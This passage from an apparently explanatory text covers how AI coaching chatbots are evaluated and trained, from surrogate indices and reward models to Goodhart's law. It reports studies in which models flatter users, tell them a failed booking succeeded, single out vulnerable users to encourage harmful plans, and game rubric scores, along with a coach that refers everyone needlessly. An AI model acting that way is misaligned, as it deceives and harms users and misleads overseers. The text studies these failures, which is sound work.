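### Predicting the late result from early ones

A developer who can neither wait for the late result nor simulate it can try to predict it. Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang, who are economists and statisticians, proposed a method for this in 2019 called the surrogate index. It combines several early results into one prediction of a late result:

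surrogate index = average late result, in earlier data, of people who had the same early results

In symbols:

index = E(Y | S₁, S₂, S₃)

Y is the late result, S₁ to S₃ are the early results, and E is the expected value. The formula usually also includes background facts such as age and income. The developer estimates it using data on people already followed long enough to observe Y. The developer then runs a short trial of the coach, calculates the index for each participant, and subtracts the control group's average from the coached group's.

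Suppose the late result is the employee's satisfaction with her working life after a year, from 0 to 10. An earlier survey followed 2,000 employees who were thinking of resigning and found that this formula predicted it best:

index = 2 + 0.4 × hours of sleep + 0.3 × alternatives explored + 0.2 × confidence in the decision

The developer then runs a trial that lasts one month.

| Early result | Average without the coach | Average with the coach | Added to the predicted gain |
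|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of sleep | 6.5 | 7.0 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 |
| Alternatives explored | 2 | 3 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 |
| Confidence in the decision (0–10) | 5 | 7 | 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 |

The index predicts that coached employees will be 0.9 points more satisfied after a year, and the developer has this estimate eleven months early. Several early results usually predict better than one because each may capture a different way the coach helps.

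The method makes the strong assumption that, among people with the same early results, those who had the coach will do as well later, on average, as those who did not. It also assumes that early results predict later ones in the same way in the new trial as in the earlier data.

A coach can break this assumption by changing an early sign without producing the outcome that normally follows it. In the survey, confident employees may have been more satisfied a year later because they had good reasons for confidence, such as a firm job offer. A coach that tells everyone they are making a brave choice raises their confidence without getting them job offers. Cheng and colleagues found that an agreeable chatbot makes people feel more in the right. If all the confidence the coach adds comes from this kind of reassurance, 0.4 points of the predicted 0.9-point gain are false and the real gain is 0.5.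 If the extra confidence also leads people to resign too early, and this lowers their satisfaction by 0.7 points on average, they end up 0.2 points worse off with the coach, although the index still predicts a gain of 0.9.

The index can also be too low, for example if the coach teaches people to negotiate and nothing measured in the first month reflects that skill.

Using AI for homework also seems to have harmed learning in China. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, studied 26,811 secondary-school students over 30 months. After students started using AI, their homework scores rose by 18%, but their marks in monthly exams without AI fell by 20% within six months. Their scores in the entrance exams for high school and university fell by 24% and 18%, and the full loss appeared only after about two years.

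Suppose a school had found, before its students used AI, that those with 10% higher homework scores later got 5% higher entrance-exam scores. An index based on homework alone would have predicted a 9% gain in exam scores from the 18% rise in homework scores. Good homework had indicated that a student understood the material, but AI could now produce it for students who did not. Strömberg and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to the roughly 80% of AI users who finished their homework suspiciously fast and still scored well. Users who spent as long on homework as other students lost little.

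This evidence is weaker than a randomised trial because students chose whether and when to start using AI. The researchers had to assume that, without AI, users' marks would have changed in the same way as those of students who never used it. The estimated losses are also very large, at 1.4 standard deviations for the monthly exams, which is a reason for some caution about their exact size, but their direction agrees with the experiment in Turkey.

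The monthly exams gave a far better early warning than the homework, because students had to take them without AI. A developer building an index for an AI coach could likewise prefer early results that the coach cannot produce for the client, such as a decision exercise the client does alone or a line manager's report that she has asked for a transfer. Her confidence and mood right after a conversation are riskier measures, because the coach can change both with a few kind words.

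He can also check the index against any earlier trials of coaches that followed people for a year, by comparing what it would have predicted after a month with what happened. At present he would have little to check it against, since the longest of the goal-attainment trials ran for about ten months and used a scripted chatbot. He could start by following some of the participants in his own trial for the full year, which would let him test the index and collect feedback from clients who know how the advice turned out. If the next version of the coach is more flattering, he will have to repeat the check, because confidence may no longer predict what it used to.

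## How is a judgement of quality turned into a training signal?

A developer who can score an AI coach's replies can also train the coach to earn higher scores. Training usually takes far more scores than evaluation, because the coach writes many thousands of replies during training and each needs a score. Experts and clients can't rate that many, so developers collect a limited number of human judgements and train a reward model to imitate them.

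### From choices to scores

The developer starts with a set of messages from clients, has the coach write two replies to each, and asks a rater which reply is better. The developer then trains the reward model to give each reply a score, so that replies with higher scores are the ones raters tend to choose. The standard way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for ranking things by comparing them in pairs:

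probability that the rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

Suppose the reward model gives 1.2 to a reply that asks the employee about her savings and 0.4 to one that praises her courage. The difference is 0.8, so the model predicts a 0.69 probability that the rater will prefer the first reply. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same prediction. The scores therefore indicate only which reply is probably better, not whether either is good.

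To improve the predictions, the developer calculates a loss for each pair:

loss = −log(probability the model gave to the reply the rater chose)

If the rater chose the question, the loss is −log(0.69), or 0.37. If she chose the praise, it is −log(0.31), or 1.17. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss over all the pairs, so the choices it had given a low probability change it most. The trained model can then score replies that nobody has rated.

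Finally, the developer trains the coach to maximise:

average reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the trained coach's probabilities for its replies differ from those it started with. The penalty is needed because the reward model learned from replies like the original coach's, and its scores for very different replies may be meaningless. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. In theory, the best coach by this formula gives each reply its original probability multiplied by exp(reward ÷ β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the original coach asked the question half the time and gave the praise the other half, the trained coach would ask the question 69% of the time with a β of 1, and 98% with a β of 0.2. Training can thus turn a modest preference among raters into something the coach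 does almost every time.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, adjusts the coach directly, without a separate reward model. It makes the chosen replies more likely and the rejected ones less likely than they were under the starting model. It uses the same Bradley–Terry formula, so it depends just as much on who made the choices.

### The rater decides what the coach learns

Suppose the developer asks clients, coaches and clinicians to compare a reply that endorses the employee's plan to resign with one that questions it. Clients choose the endorsement 90% of the time, coaches 10% and clinicians 20%. The table shows what a reward model would learn from each group and from two mixtures of the groups.

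| Who supplies the choices | How often they choose the endorsement | Endorsement's score minus the question's |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 90% | +2.2 |
| Coaches | 10% | −2.2 |
| Clinicians | 20% | −1.4 |
| All three equally | 40% | −0.4 |
| 80% clients, 10% coaches, 10% clinicians | 75% | +1.1 |

When each group makes an equal share of the choices, the reward model learns that the question is slightly better, although every group strongly prefers one response or the other. If most of the choices come from clients, who are easier to recruit, it learns that the endorsement is better, even though each group's preferences are the same in the last two rows.

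With more than two replies, pooling raters' judgements can make the winner depend on which other replies are compared. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that, when raters differ in ways the training data doesn't record, Bradley–Terry training ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option credit for every rival it beats. Suppose three clients rank endorsement first, the question second and a referral last, while two clinicians rank the question first, the referral second and endorsement last. The question beats a rival seven times and the endorsement six, so the reward model favours the question. If the developer drops the referral from the comparisons, the endorsement wins by three votes to two. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that this kind of training inherits the Borda count's known faults, including that it can overrule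 a majority.

Pooling preserves some things that raters agree on. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) proves that if all raters dislike unsafe behaviour strongly enough to outweigh everything they disagree about, the pooled model will also rank safe behaviour above unsafe. The proof assumes unlimited data and that raters agree on what is unsafe.

Experts may not share such a view. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 language-model replies to invented mental-health messages. Although the psychiatrists used the same rubric, their intraclass correlations were only 0.09 to 0.30. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a developer most needs a clear signal. Interviews revealed three approaches: putting safety first, putting keeping the person engaged first, and giving more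 weight to culture. Jafari and colleagues call averaged ratings "arithmetic compromises" between these philosophies. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each view is. Adding more raters would make the average more precise, but it still wouldn't represent anyone's considered opinion.

Other studies report much better agreement. Two psychotherapists agreed on 174 of 200 pairs of counselling replies in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025). Part of the difference is probably that raters agree more easily when one reply has an obvious fault. Even when comparing pairs, experts can disagree for good reasons. *Roleplaying with Structure* (2025) describes two clinical experts who chose opposite replies. One liked a reply because it guided the client gradually, while the other worried about blurring the boundary between client and therapist.

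Lay raters pose a different problem because they can miss when a response sides with the user. For *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts in its default style, as a friend and as a therapist. The friend responses agreed more with posters' accounts of what had happened and who was to blame, while the therapist responses more often suggested another way to see it. Lay raters found the different versions about equally helpful. By majority vote, they noticed only 60% of the cases in which two clinically trained raters had both found such agreement. A reward model trained on these lay raters' preferences would do little to steer the coach away from siding with the employee against her manager.

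The criterion raters apply matters as much as who they are. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 335 people who had experienced mental-health problems, 63% of whom put empathy first. The researchers trained one model on preferences for empathy alone and another on empathy and safety together, then compared them with several other models on 600 questions. A language model playing 50 of the survey's patients judged the comparisons.

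| Trained on | Comparisons won on empathy | Comparisons won on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy alone | 93.6% | 47.8% |
| Empathy and safety | 77.6% | 62.6% |

A developer who trained only on what most patients ranked first would have chosen the less safe of the two. Overall, clinicians preferred a later version, trained on six criteria, to the original model. But their agreement on overall preference was barely above chance (κ = 0.05), so "better overall" was a poor instruction even for professionals.

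### A checklist as the reward

A developer can reward the coach for meeting a checklist like those in HealthBench, instead of asking which reply is better. For mathematics and coding problems, the checklist needs only one item, whether the answer is correct. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended this training to medical and scientific questions that need longer lists. Its basic reward, like a HealthBench score, is the weight of the criteria an answer meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

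Rubrics as Rewards gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. It also added 0.9 when an answer avoided a known pitfall, whereas HealthBench subtracts points for harmful content. If a rubric had one criterion of each kind, a reply that did nothing for an employee except avoid telling her to resign tomorrow would still score 0.9 ÷ 2.9, or 0.31.

Gunjal and colleagues had a small model write 16 answers to each question. An LLM judge scored the answers, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. In one experiment, they trained versions of the model on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 others. The judge always gave a single score from 1 to 10, but the researchers varied the material it could consult.

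| What the judge could consult during training | Trained model's HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A checklist an AI wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A checklist by physicians | 34.8% |
| A checklist an AI wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Checklists clearly helped, but they had an advantage in this test because HealthBench also grades answers by checklist. In the paper's main experiments, the model that judged answers during training also graded the final test. Gains were up to 31% on HealthBench but only up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test, which needs no such judge.

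Two of the results are discouraging for coaching. A single list of general criteria did worse than lists written for each question, so "listens well" and "is concise" probably won't be enough to train a coach. Removing the pitfalls from the lists also made no difference to the score. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the AI writing the lists could not predict which mistakes the model would make. Nobody has a reference answer to whether the employee should resign, so a coaching developer would need experts to write the lists or would have to accept the weaker lists produced without a reference answer. They also did not test training on conversations with several turns.

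Checklists and learned preferences have different strengths:

| | Learned preferences | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | One score with no reasons | A result for each item, if the judge marks items separately |
| Cost | Many human comparisons, then cheap scoring | Expert time for each kind of problem, then a judge for every reply |
| Coverage | Anything raters respond to, including length and flattery | Only what the writer thought of |

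A developer can combine them, or mix checklists with facts that a program can verify, such as the employee's notice period. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes one study in which a mixture of verifiable and checklist rewards worked better than either alone.

A single reward also discards most of the judge's assessment. The judge might give 8 out of 10 to both a kind but vague reply and a precise but cold one, and training then treats them the same. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead has the judge write general advice, and trains a model to answer as it would if given that advice. (The "coach" here advises a language model, not a person.) Models trained on the advice did better on most tests than models trained on checklist scores. In one comparison, the score-trained model improved more on its training questions but less on new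 ones, which suggests it had partly learned to write what the judge scores highly.

### Which turn deserves the credit?

So far, each score belongs to a single reply. But if the employee finishes a twenty-turn conversation with a sensible plan, the developer has to decide which of the coach's turns to reward. Rewarding all of them equally would also encourage the clumsy question that nearly made her end the conversation early. Scoring each turn separately could give too little credit to a plain question that gets her to mention the two missed deadlines, which makes all the later advice better.

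One solution is to try several replies at the same point in a conversation, continue from each, and compare what follows. This requires a simulated client, because a real one can't have the same conversation 81 times.

Long, Fu and colleagues (2026) used this method to train a language model as a coach in motivational interviewing (*Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization*). A second language model played clients with invented jobs, illnesses and goals. After a few opening exchanges, the coach wrote three possible replies, and the simulated client gave three possible responses to each. The conversation branched the same way once more, producing 81 versions.

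An LLM judge then scored every coach message from 1 to 5 on three skills: encouraging the client's own arguments for change, responding to her arguments against it, and empathy. The scores reflected how the coach handled these moments, not how much change talk the client produced. Before scoring, the judge classified the client as engaged, torn, resistant, emotional or just giving information, because a good question for an engaged client can be a bad one for a client in tears. It then labelled each sentence of the coach's message, for example as a reflection or unsolicited advice.

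The researchers passed the scores back through the tree with this formula, separately for each skill:

value of a message = judge's score for it + 0.5 × average value of the messages that could come next

Each message is worth its own score plus half the average value of the next message. The client's messages score zero, so their value comes only from what follows. Suppose two coach messages both score 3, but the coach's next and final message averages 5 after the first and 2 after the second. The client's responses in between are worth 2.5 and 1. The first coach message is then worth 3 + 0.5 × 2.5, or 4.25, and the second is worth 3 + 0.5 × 1, or 3.5. The first is worth more because it made the coach's next turn easier.

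The formula applies the 0.5 twice between one coach message and the next, so each later turn counts for a quarter as much as the one before it. A question that helps five turns later gets about a thousandth of the credit. The value also includes only the judge's opinion of the coach's later messages, so if the employee asks for a transfer on Wednesday because of something the coach said on Sunday, no turn gets credit for it.

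### A coach and its client, trained against each other

For training, Long and colleagues paired two coach messages only if one was at least as good as the other on all three skills and better on at least one. This meant they didn't have to decide how to weigh empathy against change talk. They then used DPO to make the coach favour the better message. They trained the simulated client to favour responses that led to worse coaching, so that the client became harder to handle as the coach improved.

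After 12 rounds, they tested the coach on four simulated clients and compared it with GPT-5.5 and with the coach before this training, when it had only learned to imitate example conversations. One version of GPT-5.5 had the same short instructions as the trained coach, and another could read the judge's scoring rules.

| Coach | Average score (1–5) | Sentences that break the method's rules |
|---|---|---|
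| Trained with the simulated client | 4.24 | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.5 with the scoring rules | 3.99 | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.5 with the short instructions | 3.73 | 11.6% |
| Before this training | 2.77 | 25.5% |

Nearly all of the trained coach's lead over GPT-5.5 given the scoring rules came from one of the four clients, a version of the simulated client used in the coach's training. With that client, the coach scored 4.25 and GPT-5.5 scored 3.33. Across the other three, which were not used in its training, the coach led by only about 0.03, and it scored lower than GPT-5.5 with one of them. However, the coach broke far fewer rules with every client for which GPT-5.5's figures can be compared. With a resistant client, for instance, less than 1% of the coach's sentences broke a rule, compared with more than 25% for GPT-5.5 given the scoring rules.

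The same model acted as the judge in training and in the test, so the results show that the coach learned to satisfy this judge. To check the judge, the researchers asked one practitioner of motivational interviewing to compare 80 pairs of messages using the same rules. The practitioner agreed with the judge on 62 of them, or 78%. These pairs had the largest differences in value, so agreement on ordinary pairs may well be lower. Agreement with the judge fell from 90% in the third round to 65% in the ninth, then recovered to 75% in the twelfth. Long and colleagues suggest that as the coach improved, both messages in a pair became competent, which made it harder to choose between them.

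Even perfect agreement would show only that the judge applied the rules as a trained person would. The rules penalise unsolicited advice, so unless the employee asked, a coach trained on them might not tell her that she could lose unemployment benefit by resigning.

### Do simulated clients behave like real ones?

Language models usually simulate clients who are too easy to coach. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) cites studies in which simulated clients were unusually open, receptive and emotionally stable, whereas nearly all real clients resist at some point in counselling. A coach trained on such simulated clients could learn that one kind question is enough to get a client to disclose, for example, missed deadlines.

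Joint training made Long and colleagues' simulated client harder to coach, but not necessarily more realistic. Before the training, about 80% of its messages to a fixed test coach were ambivalent and 14% were emotional. By the eighth round, 83% were emotional. The researchers explain that emotional messages were the easiest way to lower the coach's marks, because the coach loses marks for pursuing change while the client is upset. Some real clients are this distressed, but nothing in the training rewarded the simulated client for resembling them.

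A difficult simulated client can still be useful, just as a flight simulator can be useful when it gives pilots more engine failures than they will ever meet. A coach that stays patient with such a client has shown some robustness, but it is risky to treat the coach's score as a forecast of how it will do with real people. *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026) presents a simulated client that discloses information more sensibly and separates good counsellors from bad ones better than earlier simulations. The paper also says that further studies must establish whether success with the simulation predicts success with people.

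A developer could test this by having several coaches talk to both simulated and real employees. If the same coach ranks first with both groups, the simulation is good enough for choosing between coaches, even if its clients don't sound quite human. The simulation still couldn't show whether a client follows the advice, because it ends when the conversation does.

### Testing the reward model itself

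Developers usually test a reward model on held-out preferences, which are rated pairs of replies that they didn't use to train it. Its accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the rater's chosen reply higher, so random guessing would get about 50%.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PRMB*, built a harder test from 118 cases of cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured treatment that helps people examine their thoughts and change their behaviour. Each case has six sessions, and the reward model gets a summary of what happened earlier. In about 7,000 pairs of replies, the better reply is the counsellor's original, and the worse one is by a language model told to include a subtle fault that therapy patients have complained about, such as not listening. Three practitioners each chose the counsellor's reply in 86% to 94% of a sample of 200 pairs.

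In about 7,000 other cases, the reward model picks the counsellor's reply from five. This is closer to how it is used in training, where the coach is rewarded for whichever reply scores highest. If its errors were independent, a reward model that gets 90% of pairs right would rank the counsellor's reply above all four others only 66% of the time. Zhou and colleagues report that higher scores on their test were associated with better counselling dialogue when the reward model was used to select replies. This is more informative than accuracy alone, but dialogue quality is a process measure and doesn't show whether anyone recovered.

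The better reply always comes from the original case and the worse one from a language model told to make a mistake, so a reward model could also reach high accuracy just by recognising the style of the original cases. The researchers removed replies of very unusual length, which rules out one such shortcut but not all of them.

Even if the model learns no shortcuts, held-out accuracy measures only how well it predicts its raters' choices. If the raters overlook a coach siding with the client, the held-out choices will contain that error, and a model with 100% accuracy will repeat it. Because accuracy is an average, it can also be high when the model makes a few serious mistakes, such as those about self-harm.

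A reward model's rare errors matter more during training, because training favours replies with high scores, including those that score highly by mistake. Suppose 2% of the coach's possible replies are flattering ones that the reward model greatly overrates. If the coach writes 100 replies and keeps the one with the highest score, there is an 87% chance that at least one is flattering, in which case the coach will probably keep a flattering one. Yet these errors would barely lower the reward model's accuracy on a test of ordinary pairs.

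To find out whether training on a reward model helps clients, the developer has to run a randomised trial comparing the trained coach with the version from before the training, using real clients and an outcome measure that does not come from the reward model.

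## What goes wrong when a coach is optimised for a stand-in such as satisfaction?

The risk in training a coach to raise its clients' ratings is an instance of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart made the original point in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, and the familiar wording came later.

Selection alone can produce this effect. The table shows six invented replies to the employee who wants to resign. A reply's rating is its usefulness plus its flattery, as in the earlier example of flattering coaches. Its benefit here is its usefulness minus its flattery.

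| Reply | Usefulness | Flattery | Rating | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats her story back to her | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Praises her patience and suggests sleeping on it | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Asks about her savings | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Sympathises and lists alternatives to resigning | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Sympathises, lists alternatives and helps her compare them | 6 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Calls her brave and her manager toxic, and polishes the letter | 1 | 7 | 8 | −6 |

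The reply that calls her brave has the highest rating of all and does the most harm. A developer who saw only the first five replies would miss this and reasonably trust the rating, because rating and benefit have a correlation of 0.90 among those five.

Now suppose the coach writes that reply only 1% of the time and each of the other five 19.8% of the time. The developer has the coach draft several replies and send the one with the highest rating.

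| Drafts to choose from | Average rating | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 4.1 |
| 16 | 7.1 | 3.3 |
| 64 | 7.5 | −0.2 |
| 100 | 7.6 | −2.0 |

With five drafts, selecting the highest-rated one mostly removes weak replies, so clients benefit. Beyond that, few weak replies are left to remove, and extra drafts mainly increase the chance of a flattering one. The rating still keeps rising. *Chasing the Tail* (2025), a paper on training with rubrics, similarly argues that results depend on how accurate the proxy is among the best replies, not on its overall accuracy.

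### A score that rises while quality falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far a developer can optimise against a reward model before quality falls. Paying people to judge every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers had a large "gold" reward model do the judging and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model for the smaller models' scores.

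The gold score rose, peaked and fell, even as the score from the smaller reward model kept rising. This is overoptimisation. Two formulas fitted the gold score well, one for choosing the best of several drafts and one for reinforcement learning:

best of several drafts: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the optimised model has moved from the original. The number α reflects how fast quality improves at first, and β reflects how strongly the reward model's errors later reduce it. (This β is not the penalty used in training.) If α is 1 and β is 0.25, choosing among drafts works best at a distance of 2, which takes about 150 drafts. At a distance of 4, the replies are no better than the original model's. Gao and colleagues devised the formula for choosing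 among drafts using up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more training data both raised gold scores. A larger language model gave better replies but did not overoptimise noticeably more.

Random errors in the reward model would not by themselves explain the fall. In the simplest case, where true quality and the errors are independent and both follow bell curves, a fixed share of any gain in the score is real:

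real share of the gain = variance of true quality ÷ (variance of true quality + variance of the errors)

If quality has a variance of 4 and the error in the score has a variance of 1, 80% of the gain in score is real, so quality still rises, but more slowly than the score. For quality to fall, something else must happen, such as a pattern in the training data failing to hold outside it. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may give high scores to answers so long that the extra words no longer help. The same could happen with praise, because good coaching often includes a little encouragement.

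These experiments used GPT-3 models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that, like DPO, have no separate reward model, and fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to them. Correcting for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

For coaching, the main limit of the 2022 study is that its gold scores came from a model. The study could measure how far a reward model diverged from the judgements it learned from, but not how well those judgements reflected what people need. A coach could therefore maximise client satisfaction and still be well past the point where more satisfaction meant more benefit.

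### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Someone with a resignation letter ready would be especially vulnerable to being urged to act on impulse.

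OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

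Changing the weights on two reward signals can make a coach more flattering, even if the signals themselves stay the same. Suppose an honest reply scores 5 points higher than a flattering one on the main signal and 4 points lower on the thumbs signal. The honest reply has the higher combined score as long as the thumbs signal carries less than about 56% of the weight. Above that, the flattering reply scores higher, and training makes it more common.

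Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the tests required for launch tracked sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and launched the new version.

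The A/B test was a weak check for flattery because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the company had just trained the model to improve. A flattering model would do well in the test for the same reason it did well in training.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In a longer account, it promised to test for sycophancy before launches, give more weight to expert testers and offer some users an early trial. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good.

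OpenAI's accounts of the April update do not include a comparison in which only the thumbs signal changed, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from users' ratings rather than the other changes.

### A chatbot that learned whom to mislead

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a model learns mainly from users' feedback. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. They trained the model on its best-rated and worst-rated conversations, collected new ones and repeated the process.

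In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded it for supporting them. Within a few rounds, it learned to encourage them. In another setting, the model tried to book trips for users, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about errors and could not see the tool, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

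The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users reward harmful encouragement. Even when 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognise them from what they revealed about themselves and to encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In the main version, the model could read that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, but the result also held when the researchers removed that hint.

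This kind of harm barely shows in averages. If a coach gives bad advice to 90% of the 2% of clients who are vulnerable, and to nobody else, only 1.8% of its conversations contain bad advice. A test set without vulnerable clients would contain no bad advice at all. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity on the model trained with 2% vulnerable users, and its scores did not differ from the original model's.

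Attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in the booking setting, the trained model stopped lying and began talking users out of their trips instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

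No real person took part, and the researchers instructed the simulated users to reward harm. The experiments therefore show what training can produce if some clients reward bad advice and can be recognised from what they write, but not how common such clients are. A client who tells an AI coach that nobody else understands her may be giving it a sign that she would reward bad advice.

### What Claude's users rated highly

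Sharma, McCain and colleagues, a group of Anthropic researchers and academics, searched for related problems in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026). They looked for three risks: that a conversation could distort the user's beliefs about reality, that the user was handing her moral judgements over to Claude, and that she was letting Claude make important personal decisions or take important personal actions for her. They call these forms of "disempowerment potential", because a transcript rarely shows what happened next.

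Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But the risks were concentrated in the subjects people bring to coaches. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk, compared with less than 1% of those about software. In some conversations, Claude declared a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing one side of the story. In others, it wrote personal messages that users seemed to send word for word.

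In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. This was true for each of the three risks.

The pattern changed when the conversation contained signs that harm had already happened. Ratings were well below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values or adopted moral judgements that weren't their own. Many of these users expressed regret, and some who had sent messages drafted by Claude came back to say "it wasn't me". But a client's rating can reflect harm only if the client notices it before rating. When users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, ratings stayed above average, perhaps because the users did not know the beliefs were false.

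These comparisons do not prove that people prefer harmful advice. Users chose whether to rate, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. Some users may have had good reasons for wanting a direct answer. The classifications also came from a model, Claude Opus 4.5. More than 95% of them were within one step of a human's, but that is a loose test on a four-step scale.

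Sharma and colleagues also tested whether one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, would push Claude towards disempowering replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited such replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the reward model to select answers. Stronger selection barely changed the share of disempowering answers. This is mildly reassuring, since it suggests that a reward model with broader aims need not amplify the disempowering replies that users rate with a thumbs up, although this one did not reduce them much either.

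### Easy goals, ritual questions and needless referrals

Weighting goals by difficulty discourages a coach from steering clients towards easy ones, but a coach trained on the weighted score could learn to inflate the difficulty ratings instead. If it persuades the employee to rate updating her CV as 5 out of 7 for difficulty, finishing it scores 5, while getting 60% of the way to a new job rated 7 scores only 4.2. This is a prediction, because the goal-attainment trials did not train coaches on such scores.

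A rubric can reward a coach for asking certain questions even when they don't make sense. If it gives points for asking about savings, the coach may ask every client, even one who has just said she has a year's salary in the bank. The closest evidence comes from medicine and science. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained small models on rubric scores and had three stronger models that played no part in training check the results.

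When a model was trained with a weak LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, its rubric scores from that judge rose sharply, but its scores from three stronger judges rose much less. In the medical training, all three stronger judges rejected 39% of the model's newly earned points early on and 65% by the end. The weak judge often gave full credit for meeting half of a criterion. In coaching, a similar judge might award the points for "asks about savings and notice period" when the coach asked only about savings.

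A stronger judge greatly reduced these errors but did not fix the problems with the rubric. The stronger judges preferred the trained model's answers when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's when they judged overall quality without it. Training had made answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant, because the rubrics mostly rewarded including things. All the judges were language models, so the study does not show that people would agree.

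Safety scores can also reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose 10 of 1,000 clients urgently need a doctor or a lawyer, and a developer counts only how many of them the coach fails to refer. A coach that refers everyone would get a perfect score and pass a safety gate, but it would send 990 people away without the help they came for. Counting needless referrals too would reveal this problem, though experts would have to agree on which referrals are needless. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes another problem, in which LLM judges give high marks for empty assurances and generic safety advice when the content the rubric required is missing.

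A coach judged by engagement, measured as time spent or return visits, scores highest with clients who cannot manage without it. Sharma and colleagues found Claude users who asked whether to shower or eat first and were distressed about reaching message limits. A developer looking only at usage figures would mistake this dependence for loyalty. Among conversations with moderate or severe reliance, about a quarter involved people whose other sources of support had collapsed.

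### Letting people rate the advice after they see the result

If ratings come too early, one remedy is to delay them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose showing raters the likely consequences of advice before asking for their verdict. They call this reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. It works in four steps:

1. The chatbot advises a simulated client.
2. The client makes a decision.
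3. A language model simulates what happens next.
4. A rater judges the advice in light of the outcome, and the developer trains the chatbot on that judgement.

The chatbot can no longer earn a high rating merely by raising the client's hopes. Its claims can still influence the decision, but not what the simulation shows afterwards. This holds even if the simulation is sometimes wrong.

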